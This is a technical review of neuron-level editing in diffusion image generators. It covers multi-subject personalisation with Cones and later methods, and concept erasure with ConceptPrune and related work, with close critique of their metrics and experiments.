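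| 2 | 2.43% | 3.41 MB | 0.337 / 0.698 | 0.314 / 0.685 | 0.283 / 0.673 |
| 3 | 4.54% | 4.96 MB | 0.301 / 0.685 | 0.289 / 0.669 | 0.263 / 0.631 |
| 4 | 7.01% | 7.75 MB | 0.285 / 0.653 | 0.269 / 0.632 | 0.238 / 0.597 |

Cones, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion score similarly for one subject. Images from Cones match the prompt slightly better than those from DreamBooth but resemble the photographs slightly less. With more subjects, Cones scores highest on both text alignment and image alignment, and its lead over Custom Diffusion in image alignment grows from 0.003 to 0.021. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

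Image alignment falls partly because the score compares the whole picture with the photographs of each subject and averages the results. Even a perfect picture of a woman with earrings and sunglasses beside a lake would look less like a photograph of the earrings than a close-up would. A low score can therefore mean either that the picture is crowded or that a subject is missing.

For four subjects, Cones needs just under 11% as much storage as Custom Diffusion. Custom Diffusion needs 72 megabytes and DreamBooth needs 3.3 gigabytes, regardless of the number of subjects.

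Liu and colleagues illustrate the comparison with the best two of 20 pictures for each method. For the user study, they kept the best two of 50 for each prompt. Fifty annotators then chose which of four methods (Cones, DreamBooth, Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion) best matched the prompt, and which best matched the photographs. For one subject, DreamBooth won the vote on likeness with 28.00%. Cones received 25.17%, about what it would get if annotators chose at random. For four subjects, Cones received 37.83% of the votes on text and 35.33% on likeness, compared with 33.17% and 34.17% for Custom Diffusion. With three groups of subjects and four prompts per group, each question received 600 votes, so Cones led on likeness by seven votes.

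Choosing the best pictures also hides how often a method fails. If a method gets one picture in ten right, a batch of 50 has a 97% chance of containing at least two good ones. The study compares what users could get if they were willing to sort through 50 pictures, which is reasonable but doesn't measure how reliable the methods are.

### A retest without picking the best pictures

Many of the same researchers soon ran a stricter test when they introduced Cones 2, the successor method that damo-vilab released, and compared it with Cones and other methods. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures from five random seeds for each of 16 combinations of subjects and prompt, and did not report selecting among the results. They then asked 25 users yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contained the customised cat.

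With one subject, 69.60% of the answers about likeness were positive for Cones. This share fell to 57.50% with two subjects, 37.94% with three and 28.75% with four. On questions about the prompt alone, such as whether the picture showed any cat, the share of positive answers for Cones fell from 76.85% with one subject to 42.10% with four.

The CLIP scores hardly reflect this. With four subjects, Cones scored 0.271 on text alignment and 0.638 on image alignment, not far below the 0.285 and 0.653 in the original experiments. A method can evidently score in this range and still fail most of the time. Cones 2 scored only 0.035 higher on image alignment, yet it received 59.08% positive answers on likeness, about twice the share for Cones.

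The comparison was uneven because Cones 2 uses user-supplied boxes that mark where each subject belongs. Custom Diffusion's result of 25.44% for four subjects may also have been lowered by short training, since the *Cones 2* team trained it for 250 steps per subject, compared with 1,200 for Cones. Still, the decline in Cones's results from one subject to four doesn't depend on comparison with the other methods.

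*Cones 2* also criticises the training required for each new combination. After refining a mask for subjects A and B, a user who wants A, B and C has to run the search again. Joining masks without refinement would avoid this, but the retest includes no scores for that version.

### Missing subjects and mixed features

The failures take three main forms. A subject may be missing from the picture. Features may move from one subject to another, giving a cat the markings of the dog next to it. The model may also draw the subjects correctly but ignore other words in the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' examples, DreamBooth leaves out a chair, and competing methods draw a toy tortoise without the requested sweater.

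*Cones 2* traces the first two problems to the attention maps. According to the paper, a subject goes missing when its word does not get enough attention anywhere in the image, and features mix when the regions for two words overlap. The paper tests this by editing the maps directly. When the edit only strengthened each word in its own box, features still moved between subjects. When it only weakened each word in the other subjects' boxes, some subjects disappeared. The pictures came out right when the edit did both.

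Similar subjects are the hardest to combine. Cones badly mixed up the features of two particular dogs when the prompt asked for both. Adding the same box guidance improved the pictures but did not eliminate the mixing. Attention maps therefore can't fully explain it, and something in the Cones edit itself must be blending the dogs, even though each has its own made-up word.

### How separate the neurons are

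Liu and colleagues suggest that masks can be joined because concept neurons are "well disentangled", meaning that different subjects use largely different weights. As evidence, they compare the concept neurons for the cat and the wooden pot in one value matrix, where the shared neurons make up 2.42% of the total.

This sounds low, but two small sets chosen at random would hardly overlap either. Suppose each mask independently covers a share $p$ of the weights. The masks then have $p^2$ of the weights in common and cover $2p-p^2$ together, so the expected overlap as a share of their union is

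$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

For $p=1.32\%$ this gives 0.66%. The measured overlap is more than three times as high, so by this estimate the cat and the pot share more neurons than two random sets would.

An exact comparison needs the share of weights silenced in that particular matrix, which the paper doesn't give. If each mask covers 4.7% of the matrix, chance predicts an overlap of 2.42%. If each covers more, the masks overlap less than chance predicts. Chance is also a crude standard because large weights are more likely to pass the Cones test, so even the neurons of unrelated subjects should overlap somewhat more than random sets do.

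The matrix may also belong to self-attention, since *Transformer for Stable Diffusion U-Net*, an annotated implementation of the network, uses the label "attn1" for self-attention too. The overlap could be different in cross-attention.

A cat and a pot are also an easy pair to separate. The two dogs, whose features Cones mixes up, would be a much better test. Repeating the search for the same cat with different random noise would also help, because the overlap between the two runs would show how stable the list of neurons is.

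The closest available check compares the joined masks for the cat and the pot with the result of a fresh search for both subjects together. The two sets share 53.27% of their neurons, far above the roughly 1.3% expected by chance for sets of this size, so the searches clearly find something real in the network. But much of the two lists differs, and Liu and colleagues report that both work about equally well for two subjects, so many of the neurons on either list must be replaceable.

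### Adding subjects one after another

A user may want to add a dog to a model today and a hat next month without losing the dog. Liu and colleagues tested a similar case by silencing the neurons for a dog and then searching for those for a chair. DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion largely lost the dog, while Cones retained it better. The paper shows this for only one pair of subjects.

Liao and colleagues designed Concept Neuron Selection for longer sequences. For the caption of each photograph, they keep the 30% of weights with the highest scores in every row of a key or value matrix. Let $M_n$ be the mask for photograph $n$ and $M_k$ the mask for unrelated prompt $k$, with 1 for a selected weight. The concept neurons are then

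$$M^{\text{concept}}=\Big(\bigwedge_{n}M_n\Big)\wedge\neg\Big(\bigwedge_{k=1}^{20}M_k\Big).$$

A weight qualifies if it passes for every photograph of the subject and fails for at least one of the 20 unrelated prompts. About 5% of the key and value weights in cross-attention qualify, or 0.13% of all the model's weights.

In a test with 100 image descriptions, 53% of the selected weights came up for every prompt. At least part of this overlap may come from the scoring rule. A weight's size is the same for every prompt, so a large weight will score highly almost regardless of the text. The shared weights therefore need not all serve image generation in general.

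The selection does depend on the prompt's wording, though. In a separate test, Liao and colleagues started with a prompt of five adjective-noun pairs, such as "orange sky" and "calm ocean", and replaced one word at a time until none of the original words remained. The more words two prompts had in common, the more their selected weights overlapped.

Different subjects share many neurons, even after the method removes the weights that every unrelated prompt selects. The average overlap between two concepts is 0.24 as a share of their union, so two sets of equal size have about 39% of their members in common. Random sets covering 5% of the weights would have an overlap of only 0.026. Across all seven concepts in a sequence, the overlap is 0.02. The average for two concepts contrasts with the 2.42% from Cones. Overlap depends so much on how researchers choose the neurons that a low value is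 hard to treat as a fact about the network.

Since the sets overlap, training on a new subject could overwrite an old one. Liao and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the DreamBooth loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\lambda_1\lVert (W_m-W_{m-1})\odot M^{\text{reg}}\rVert_2+\lambda_2\lVert (W_m-W_0)\odot M^{\text{reg}}\rVert_2.$$

$M^{\text{reg}}$ marks the weights that the new subject shares with any earlier one. $W_m$ are the weights during training on subject $m$, $W_{m-1}$ are the weights after training on the previous subject, and $W_0$ are the original weights. The penalty keeps the shared weights close to $W_{m-1}$ to protect earlier subjects, and close to $W_0$ to protect the model's general abilities.

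Liao and colleagues tested the method on three sequences of seven concepts, including animals, objects, scenes and styles. They wrote 42 prompts for each sequence, generated 50 pictures per prompt and scored the best one. They compared the method with Custom Diffusion and with Mix-of-Show, which trains a small set of extra weights for each subject and merges the sets afterwards. The table gives image alignment first and text alignment second.

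| Version | One concept | Several concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Diffusion | 67.88 / 74.92 | 65.87 / 68.70 |
| Mix-of-Show | 75.86 / 75.75 | 65.26 / 70.62 |
| Randomly chosen weights, with penalty | 73.15 / 73.30 | 65.05 / 72.92 |
| Concept neurons, no penalty | 73.06 / 74.65 | 66.89 / 77.02 |
| Concept neurons, with penalty | 74.88 / 76.95 | 67.21 / 79.22 |

The text scores are more than twice as high as those for Cones, even after allowing for the factor of 100, probably because a common version of the CLIP score also multiplies the cosine by 2.5. These scores are therefore comparable only with one another.

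Liao and colleagues ran a control that the Cones experiments lack. They trained the same number of weights at random positions and still got an image alignment of 73.15 for one concept, higher than Custom Diffusion in the same table. Careful selection raised image alignment by 1.73 points and text alignment by 3.65 for one concept, and by 2.16 and 6.30 for several. The choice of weights therefore helps, mostly in following the prompt, but training weights almost anywhere in these layers can produce much of the likeness. This means the pictures Cones produced with 32-bit training are weak evidence that its neurons are special.

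In a study with ten users, Concept Neuron Selection won 59.8% of the votes for likeness and 55.1% for matching the text, while Mix-of-Show came second with 20.2% and 22.3%. Concept Neuron Selection needs no merging step, whereas merging seven concepts with Mix-of-Show took 727 seconds and about 63 gigabytes of graphics memory. The likeness of the first subject hardly declined as the model learned six more. The comparisons did not include Cones, so the results don't show whether it is better or worse than Concept Neuron Selection. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method still mixes up the features of different subjects, but say users can correct this by specifying a region for each one.

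### Comparison with systems from 2026

Recent methods often keep the subjects apart in the picture rather than in the weights. In *MultiCompose*, Zhang, Zhao and Gao (2026) train separate key and value weights for each subject, much as Custom Diffusion does, but never merge them. The unedited model sketches a layout in the first ten rounds from ordinary words such as "cat" and "dog". Other networks then find and outline each animal in the sketch. During the remaining 40 rounds, the model estimates the noise separately for each subject, using that subject's weights and a prompt that mentions no other subject. Each estimate is used only inside the matching outline.

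On a standard collection of prompts with several subjects, this gives a text alignment of 0.798, compared with 0.738 for DreamBooth, and an image alignment of 0.689, compared with 0.664. The gains look modest, and some may come from using a newer generator, Stable Diffusion XL. For single subjects, moving Custom Diffusion to that generator increased image alignment from 0.746 to 0.777, although text alignment fell slightly.

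The gap is wider on a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, where each subject must also wear or hold a specific item. A typical prompt describes a cat wearing a tie and a dog with sunglasses. Cones 2, the method in the comparison most closely related to Cones, scored 0.691 for identity and 0.232 for putting the right item on the right subject. MultiCompose scored 0.774 and 0.627. By this measure, the 2023 method was weaker at following the rest of the prompt than at reproducing the subject.

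Zhang and colleagues also found that the usual scores can rise when the pictures get worse. When they removed the layout stage, the output collapsed to a single subject, yet text alignment reached 0.912, the highest value in that experiment. When they removed a training term that keeps the made-up word close in meaning to its category word, both measures of similarity to the photographs improved, but many requested items disappeared. *MultiBind* (2026) points out that common evaluations check each subject against its own photograph but do not measure how often subjects swap features.

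*MIBE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare pictures of two to eight interacting subjects and checked how often automatic measures agreed with them. The best of twelve standard measures, a similarity score from an image network called DINO, agreed with 63.6% of the judgments, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP was among the other eleven. Such low agreement is a reason not to read much into differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the Cones results.

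Chen and colleagues tested six image generators that take one reference picture per subject and, unlike the methods from 2023, need no training for each new subject. They counted a picture as correct only if two annotators agreed that every subject was present, looked right and did what the prompt described. GPT-Image-1.5 got 28.1% of its pictures right, Seedream 4.5 got 23.2%, Nano Banana got 19.0%, and the lowest-scoring generator got 0.6%. This standard is much stricter than the questions in the retest of Cones, so the percentages are not comparable, but the failures are similar. When a generator leaves out a person, that person's suit or facial features may appear on someone else.

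The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) concludes that no model has satisfactorily resolved the conflict between following instructions and preserving identity. Video generators have the same difficulty. In the two-person scenes of *MultiBinder* (2026), all the competing systems, including the commercial model Kling-1.6, had trouble preserving the identities. Features also leaked between subjects that were not people.

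## Finding the neurons for a concept named in a prompt

Cones needs photographs of a user's cat because the cat wasn't in the model's training data. But the model can already generate Van Gogh's style when a prompt names it, so researchers can run the model on prompts with and without the name and look for parts that respond differently. This comparison replaces the photographs, and the search needs no gradients.

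Chavhan and colleagues use it in ConceptPrune to select single weights, which they call "skilled neurons", in the feed-forward layers. The search is fairly quick, and Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to erase "parachute" with it.

### Paired prompts and activations

To find the neurons for a painter's style, Chavhan and colleagues write 20 pairs of prompts. One pair is "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", and the others replace the cat with a dog, a chair, a bottle and so on. The prompts with the painter's name are the target prompts, and the plain ones are the reference prompts.

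The model runs for 50 denoising steps on each prompt. Both prompts in a pair start from the same noise, so only the text differs in the first step. In later steps the images differ too, so a difference in neuron activity may reflect the changed image rather than the text.

The contrast uses the list of activations $h$ between the two steps of each feed-forward layer, with one entry per hidden unit at every image position. For each hidden unit $j$, ConceptPrune pools the activations from all prompts $p$ and positions $x$ into a single number, the norm:

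$$n_j=\sqrt{\sum_{p}\sum_{x}h_j(p,x)^2}.$$

Each layer and round has its own norms, one set for the target prompts ($n_j^*$) and one for the reference prompts ($n_j$).

This summary loses some information. A style can raise the norm at every position because it affects the whole picture, while a golf ball raises it at only a few. Squaring also removes the sign. If a hidden unit has an activation of 3 for Van Gogh and −3 for the plain prompt, its norm is the same for both, so the contrast misses it even though its effect on the picture has reversed.

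### The Wanda score

The next step is to score the weights in the second matrix, $W_2$. Chavhan and colleagues take the score from Wanda, a method that Sun and colleagues developed for shrinking language models. It multiplies the absolute size of a weight by the norm of the activation that the weight multiplies:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,n_j.$$

Here row $i$ of the matrix corresponds to one output of the layer, and column $j$ corresponds to one hidden unit. At any position, hidden unit $j$ contributes $W_{ij}h_j$ to output $i$. The Wanda score is the norm of that contribution over all prompts and positions. A large weight therefore scores low if its hidden unit is nearly inactive, though it would rank high by weight size alone. Liao and colleagues' score in Concept Neuron Selection has the same form, with text vectors in place of hidden activations.

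Sun and colleagues delete the weights with the lowest scores in each row, because the model can do without them. ConceptPrune uses the highest scores instead.

### Which weights qualify

A weight is a skilled neuron in a given round if it meets two conditions:

1. Its score for the target prompts is in the top $k$ per cent of its row.
2. Its score for the target prompts is higher than its score for the reference prompts.

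The value of $k$ is usually 2. The following invented example has three weights from the same row.

| Weight | Absolute size | Target norm | Reference norm | Target score | Reference score | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Met |
| B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.55 | Not met |
| C | 0.2 | 30 | 29.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | Met |

Weight A qualifies if 1.0 is high enough for the top $k$ per cent. Weight B contributes more to the picture than A, but it does not qualify because it contributes slightly more when the prompt leaves out Van Gogh.

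The size of the weight has no influence on the second condition. It appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels:

$$|W_{ij}|\,n_j^*>|W_{ij}|\,n_j\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n_j^*>n_j\qquad(W_{ij}\neq0).$$

The comparison with the reference prompts is thus a comparison of hidden units. If a hidden unit passes, so does every nonzero weight in its column. The weight matters only for the ranking within a row, which determines the outputs from which ConceptPrune disconnects the hidden unit. The rule distinguishes connections from the same hidden unit only by their size, and does not test whether one has more to do with Van Gogh than another.

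Because the ranking uses the target score and not the difference between the two scores, it also puts weight C far above A. C's hidden unit is very active whatever the prompt, and only slightly more so for Van Gogh. If only two of the three weights fit in the top $k$ per cent, they are C and B. B then fails the comparison, so ConceptPrune silences only C. A stays in the model, although its hidden unit responds most clearly to the painter. Ranking by the difference would put A first with 0.6, ahead of C with 0.1.

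The comparison has no minimum margin either. If adding the painter's name had no systematic effect, about half of the hidden units would still pass by chance, and with $k=2$ roughly 1% of the weights would qualify in each round. Applying the rule to two sets of plain prompts with different random seeds would give a baseline for these chance results.

Some evidence suggests that the comparison picks up more than chance differences. Chavhan and colleagues reversed the second condition, silencing the high-ranking weights that scored higher for the reference prompts. In their example pictures, this destroyed the object and kept Van Gogh's style, while the normal rule removed the style and kept the object.

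### Joining the first ten rounds

Hidden activations change as the picture takes shape, so each round has its own mask. ConceptPrune silences every weight that qualifies in at least one of the first $\hat t$ rounds:

$$\widehat W_2=W_2\odot\neg\left(M_1\vee M_2\vee\dots\vee M_{\hat t}\right),$$

where $M_r$ is the mask for round $r$, with 1 for a skilled neuron, $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ swaps ones and zeros. The rounds only determine the selection, and the silenced weights stay at zero for all 50 rounds of every later picture.

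For styles and objects, $\hat t$ is 10. Ten masks with $k=2$ could cover up to 20% of the weights if they had nothing in common. Chavhan and colleagues report that skilled neurons make up less than 3% of the matrices they prune, so largely the same weights must qualify round after round. (They define this share using the mask for one round. If that is what they measured, the figure doesn't show how much the rounds overlap.)

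They chose ten rounds after trying every value from 1 to 15 and inspecting the pictures for two prompts, one for Van Gogh's style and one for a parachute in a park. With too few rounds, the concept still appeared, and with more than ten, picture quality visibly declined. They explain this by saying that style and objects form early in a picture's generation and fine details form later.

The experiment doesn't fully support that explanation. Adding a round to the union can only add silenced weights, so quality might decline just because the mask gets bigger. A fairer test would compare rounds 1 to 10 with rounds 11 to 20 while silencing the same number of weights. Chavhan and colleagues also cite earlier work on pruning diffusion models that associates early time steps with edges and colours and later ones with objects and shapes, which makes it less clear why ten rounds should be enough for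 objects as well as styles.

The best number of rounds may also depend on the concept. ConceptPrune uses nine for nudity and 20 for changing a person's gender, though 20 is outside the range searched. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues argue that erasure methods based on further training cause much of their damage by treating different concepts the same way. According to Li and colleagues, SDErasure instead selects the denoising steps that matter most for each concept.

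### Silencing value units in the early rounds

*NeurErase* (Z. Chen and colleagues, 2026) differs from ConceptPrune in the kind of neuron and layer it edits and in how long the edit lasts. According to Li and colleagues, it finds output units related to the concept in the value layers of cross-attention, switches them off during the early denoising steps, and runs the later steps with the original model.

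Li and colleagues do not give NeurErase's scoring rule. They list the method as compatible with Stable Diffusion 1 and Stable Diffusion XL, meaning that its developers either tested it on these models or supplied code for them. They retested 15 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but not NeurErase, so their results don't show how it compares with ConceptPrune.

The two methods use early rounds for different reasons. A feed-forward layer works on the picture in progress, so one of its hidden units may respond strongly in round 5 and hardly at all in round 40. A value layer works only on the text vectors. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a fixed prompt also fixes the keys and values, while the result of attention varies with the picture, the round and the layer. A value unit therefore has the same output in every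 round. Silencing it only in the early rounds can still make sense if the picture takes up the concept then.

This also means that comparing value units across prompts takes little compute in principle. Researchers could compare the units' outputs for "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat" without generating any pictures, and the random seed would make no difference. But the comparison would ignore how much attention each word receives and what later layers do with its value.

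### Choosing the reference prompts

Comparing two sets of prompts picks up everything that differs between them, whether or not it belongs to the target concept. "A cat" usually produces something like a photograph, and "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" produces a painting. The images differ in Van Gogh's swirls, but also in brushstrokes, canvas texture and whatever else makes a picture look painted. ConceptPrune could therefore select neurons for painting in general.

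The retest by Li and colleagues suggests that choosing neurons by contrasting paintings with plain pictures also damages other painters' styles. After they erased Van Gogh's style with ConceptPrune, the erasure rate for the five other painters' styles, which should have survived, rose from 6.2% to 39.2%. The rate for the five unrelated objects rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

Chavhan and colleagues found that removing Van Gogh's style did little harm to the styles of other painters. They measured the CLIP similarity between each picture and its prompt. For four other painters it averaged 30.2, about the same as after UCE, an erasure method that rewrites attention weights with a formula. But their test prompts consist of a painting's title and the painter's name, so a picture of water lilies can match much of a Monet prompt even if it no longer looks like a Monet.

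A reference prompt closer to the target concept would help. Suppose one hidden unit responds to paint texture, with a norm of 6 for Van Gogh, 2 for plain prompts and 6.2 for Monet. Another responds to swirls, with a norm of 5 for Van Gogh, 2 for plain prompts and 3 for Monet. Both units would be selected if the reference were a plain prompt, but only the swirl unit would be selected if it were "a cat in the style of Monet", as desired. However, the Monet reference could also exclude features that the two painters share, even where Van Gogh's style depends on them, and the erasure might then be incomplete.

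The reference prompts for other concepts carry similar risks:

| Target prompt | Reference prompt | What else the contrast may pick up |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a naked man" | "a photo of a man" | Settings and poses that often go with nudity |
| "an English springer in a garden" | "a garden" | Dogs or animals in general |
| "a garbage truck near a house" | "a house" | Vehicles in general |
| "a photo of a man" | "a photo of a woman" | Clothes and hairstyles that the model associates with men |
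| "parachute" | Empty text | The presence of any subject at all |

The first four rows follow the patterns used in ConceptPrune, and the last column lists possible confusions, not measured ones. However, Chavhan and colleagues noticed that erasing the English springer also removed a few related breeds, which is a sign of such an error. A closer reference, "a dog in a garden", might have spared those breeds.

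Li and colleagues use the comparison with empty text in CeFlune. This is convenient because the same reference works for every concept, so nobody has to decide what the nearest alternative to a parachute is. But the comparison cannot distinguish a module that responds specifically to a parachute from one that responds the same way to a bicycle.

Another approach is to measure the concepts to be kept and subtract what they share with the target. *RASteer* (2026) does this with directions in the output of cross-attention, which it changes while the model runs. It computes the target direction $\hat f$ as the difference between average activations for prompts with and without the target, scaled to length one. It then does the same for every concept on a list to be kept. With a single such direction $\hat r$, removing the shared part completely would give

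$$f'=\hat f-\langle\hat f,\hat r\rangle\,\hat r.$$

If $\hat f$ stands for Van Gogh and $\hat r$ for Monet, the direction used for erasure leaves out the part they have in common. *RASteer* adjusts how much of that part to remove according to how strongly the two overlap. This protects only the concepts included in the list.

### Feed-forward or value layer

Chavhan and colleagues tested their rule in several places before settling on the second feed-forward matrix. The object figures below are averages over the parachute, English springer, French horn and tench. They show how often a classifier still recognised the erased object (lower is better) and how often it recognised the other objects (higher is better).

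| Weights pruned | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised | Reduction in nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward matrix | 2.2% | 82.8% | 94.1% |
| First feed-forward matrix | 32.8% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Value matrix in cross-attention | 29.4% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| Second feed-forward matrix in the text encoder | 24.0% | 62.9% | 9.1% |

Pruning the second feed-forward matrix in the U-Net also gave the strongest erasure for four of five painters. For the fifth, Salvador Dalí, pruning the value matrix worked better. Chavhan and colleagues left the key matrices out of the scores because pruning them visibly distorted objects and textures.

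This is good evidence for the feed-forward layer with ConceptPrune's rule, but weaker evidence about value layers in general, because the rule suits them badly. The inputs to a value matrix are the 768 numbers in each text vector, which are the same for every cross-attention layer and every round. The comparison with the reference prompts would therefore pass the same text numbers in every layer, and combining ten rounds would add nothing to the first. Comparing the outputs of value units uses information that the Wanda score leaves out.

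The edits also differed in size. The experiments on painters and nudity used $k=2$ for all the matrices. By Li and colleagues' weight counts, two per cent of the value weights is about 190,000, compared with 990,000 for ConceptPrune in the feed-forward layers. Silencing five times as many weights may explain part of the difference in erasure.

*ActErase* (2026) also argues for feed-forward layers, saying that they encode specialised visual patterns and process each position locally, without attention's wider interactions. This suits an edit meant to remove one kind of visual content. The risk is that a feed-forward layer responds to what is in the picture, regardless of which word in the prompt led to it. If a weight helps to draw thick brushstrokes, silencing it will affect images prompted with "thick oil paint" as well as those prompted with Van Gogh's name.

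Value layers have the advantage that they lie on the route from the prompt into the picture. A change there affects what the words contribute before the image features have absorbed it. But silencing a value unit affects every word in the prompt, including "cat", and every prompt that doesn't mention Van Gogh. Methods that subtract a direction can be more selective. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes existing methods that record the target's value vector $t$ and remove its component from the value $v$ of each token:

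$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{\langle t,v\rangle}{\langle t,t\rangle}\,t.$$

The factor $\delta$ depends on how closely $v$ aligns with $t$, so it stays small for unrelated words. But a version of the problem of painting in general remains. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* explains that the target's value vector can also contain structure shared with concepts worth keeping, such as artistic texture, the look of cartoons or the general form of a face.

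Strength of activity may also be a poor guide to meaning in these layers. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* argues, from experiments that rescale or rotate the weight vectors in key and value matrices, that concepts depend more on the direction of these vectors than on their length. If so, a score based on absolute sizes and norms could rank a weight highly without measuring its contribution to meaning.

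### Weight or unit

Silencing single weights allows a finer edit than silencing a whole hidden unit. If a unit contributes to both Van Gogh's swirls and ocean waves, an edit could remove its connections to some outputs and keep the rest. But ConceptPrune's comparison only distinguishes between hidden units, so its finer edit isn't based on finer evidence about the concept. A hidden unit with an extremely high norm can also reach the top 2% in almost every row, and removing nearly all of its column is almost the same as silencing the unit.

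Units are easier to list and to switch back on one at a time, so it is practical to test each one. Even a small selection can include units that other concepts need, or miss units that the target concept can rely on. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that silencing 23 units for Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion 1.5 removed the style but harmed pictures of unrelated things, such as a realistic man, while silencing 14 units for "dog" left the model still able to draw dogs.

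### Permanent or temporary silencing

ConceptPrune changes the weights permanently, so a company can distribute the edited model without a separate filter that users could delete. Chavhan and colleagues present this as one of its main advantages. But a weight selected for its role in the first ten rounds is also missing from the other 40, where it may have helped with details unrelated to the concept.

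Temporary silencing, as in NeurErase, leaves the later rounds intact and lets the operator turn the edit off for particular prompts. It works best when the operator runs the model on its own servers, because a user with a copy of the weights could skip the silencing step. The concept may also return once the original units are active again, so a style absent from the rough composition may still appear in the brushwork.

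### Setting k

Raising $k$ selects more of the concept's neurons but also more that serve other purposes. A small $k$ limits the damage to other content but may leave the concept in place, partly because weights like B and C fill the available positions first. Chavhan and colleagues tried values mostly between 0.5 and 5, looking for the best balance between erasing the concept and preserving other content. They settled on 2 for all styles and objects, 1 for nudity and 5 for gender.

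For Van Gogh, they measured preservation by how well pictures matched COCO captions, which rarely ask for a painting. A value of $k$ that damages the model's imitations of Monet and Picasso can therefore look harmless in this test, so tuning $k$ does not correct the error that comes from using "a cat" as the reference. The tuning would also have to include prompts for other painters, and a fair final test would then need painters not used in tuning.

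The random seed can also affect which candidates pass. Li and colleagues tested this for CeFlune by comparing the modules selected for "parachute" using 60 seeds with those selected using fewer. On average, the shared modules made up 20% of the two selections combined with one seed, 75% with 30 seeds and 83% with 50. ConceptPrune searches for weights rather than modules and pools 20 prompts for a style, so its selections may be more or less stable than CeFlune's. Repeating its search with other seeds would show how many of the same weights it selects again at a given $k$.

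## Suppressing a concept by silencing its neurons

ConceptPrune selects feed-forward weights that contribute more when a prompt names the concept than when it doesn't, and sets them to zero. Chavhan and colleagues tested the edit on objects, painters' styles, nudity and gender. Some of their figures for objects changed between the May 2024 preprint and the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. The figures here are from the later version unless the text mentions the preprint.

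### Ten objects

The object test uses Imagenette, a set of ten classes from the ImageNet photo collection that includes the church, the golf ball and the tench. Chavhan and colleagues erased one class at a time, generated 500 images per class and ran an image classifier on the results. On average, the classifier recognised the erased class in 1.7% of its images and the other nine classes in 85.9% of theirs. The preprint gives 1.8% and 80.4%. For the ICLR version, they repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 so they could compare it with the published results of other methods, which may explain the different figures.

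The classifier also misses objects in unedited pictures, so the 85.9% should be compared with a baseline. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same ten classes, and the classifier recognised the object in 90.3% of pictures. By that rough comparison, ConceptPrune lowers recognition of the other classes by four or five percentage points. UCE did slightly worse than ConceptPrune on both measures, with 2.7% recognition for erased classes and 80.2% for the others. ESD did much worse, with 12.5% and 66.9%.

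The ten classes have little in common, which makes the test easy to pass. The English springer is the only dog among them, so the test could not show whether erasing it also erases related breeds.

### Five painters

For each of five painters, Chavhan and colleagues collected 50 prompts. Erasing the painter's style reduced the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt from 42.1 to 26.9. They also report a success score of 94%, which drops each time the edited model's picture matches the prompt better than the unedited model's. The score doesn't measure how far the similarity falls, so an edit that changed pictures at random, without affecting the style, could reach about 50%.

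The prompts combine a painting's title with the painter's name, so neither measure distinguishes losing the style from losing the subject.

The results for UCE give another reason to doubt CLIP similarity scores. When Chavhan and colleagues used UCE to erase Monet, Picasso, Leonardo and Dalí in turn, pictures for the erased painter had an average similarity of 32.4. When they erased Van Gogh instead, pictures for the same four painters averaged 30.3, although their styles should have survived. Unless the prompts differed between the two tests, preserved styles scored lower than erased ones. ConceptPrune's scores are at least in the right order, with 26.3 for erased styles and 30.2 for preserved ones, but both are far below the unedited model's 42.1.

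The edit also worsened images generated from everyday COCO captions, raising the FID from 14.5 to 16.9 and lowering the CLIP similarity from 31.3 to 29.9. ConceptPrune avoids retraining, but Selective Amnesia, which retrains the whole denoising network, reached nearly the same similarity for erased painters (27.1) with an FID of 14.7 and no loss in CLIP similarity on COCO.

### Nudity and the size of the edit

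Chavhan and colleagues tested nudity removal on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures of various kinds. The unedited model produced nudity for 796 of them and the pruned model for 47, a fall of 94.1%. ESD and UCE reduced it by 88% and 85.6% respectively.

Later tests found a smaller effect. Deng and colleagues counted exposed body parts rather than pictures, and found that ConceptPrune reduced the count by 80% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (from 743 to 148) and by 87% on version 1.5 (from 718 to 94). Li and colleagues used prompts that reliably produce nudity, and the share of images in which their detector found it fell by 81%, from 75% to 14.5%. These tests used different prompts and detector thresholds, but a reduction of 80% to 95% still leaves a fair number of nude pictures if a service generates millions.

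The edit changes only a small share of the weights. Chavhan and colleagues report less than 3% of the feed-forward weights they considered for pruning, or about 0.12% of the model. Li and colleagues counted 0.09% for the parachute. These percentages are a poor measure of how much of the layers' activity disappears, because ConceptPrune removes the highest-ranked weights in each row. Removing the 2% of weights that contribute most is a much bigger intervention than removing 2% at random.

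### Switching gender

Chavhan and colleagues also contrasted prompts such as "a photo of a man" with prompts such as "a photo of a woman". Silencing the "male" neurons made the model draw women, and silencing the "female" neurons made it draw men. They tried this on 35 professions and used CLIP to classify the person's gender before and after the edit. The edit reversed the gender with a success rate of 87 ± 12%.

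The result fits two explanations equally well. The model may contain a switch for gender. A simpler explanation is that it normally draws a person as either a man or a woman, so when it can no longer draw one, it draws the other.

Most failures involved professions that the model strongly associates with one gender, such as carpenter and secretary. In some of these pictures the person vanished. The preprint lists this as a limitation of the method. Most of the weights that help to draw a man may also help to draw any carpenter, and the same may be true of the other gendered professions.

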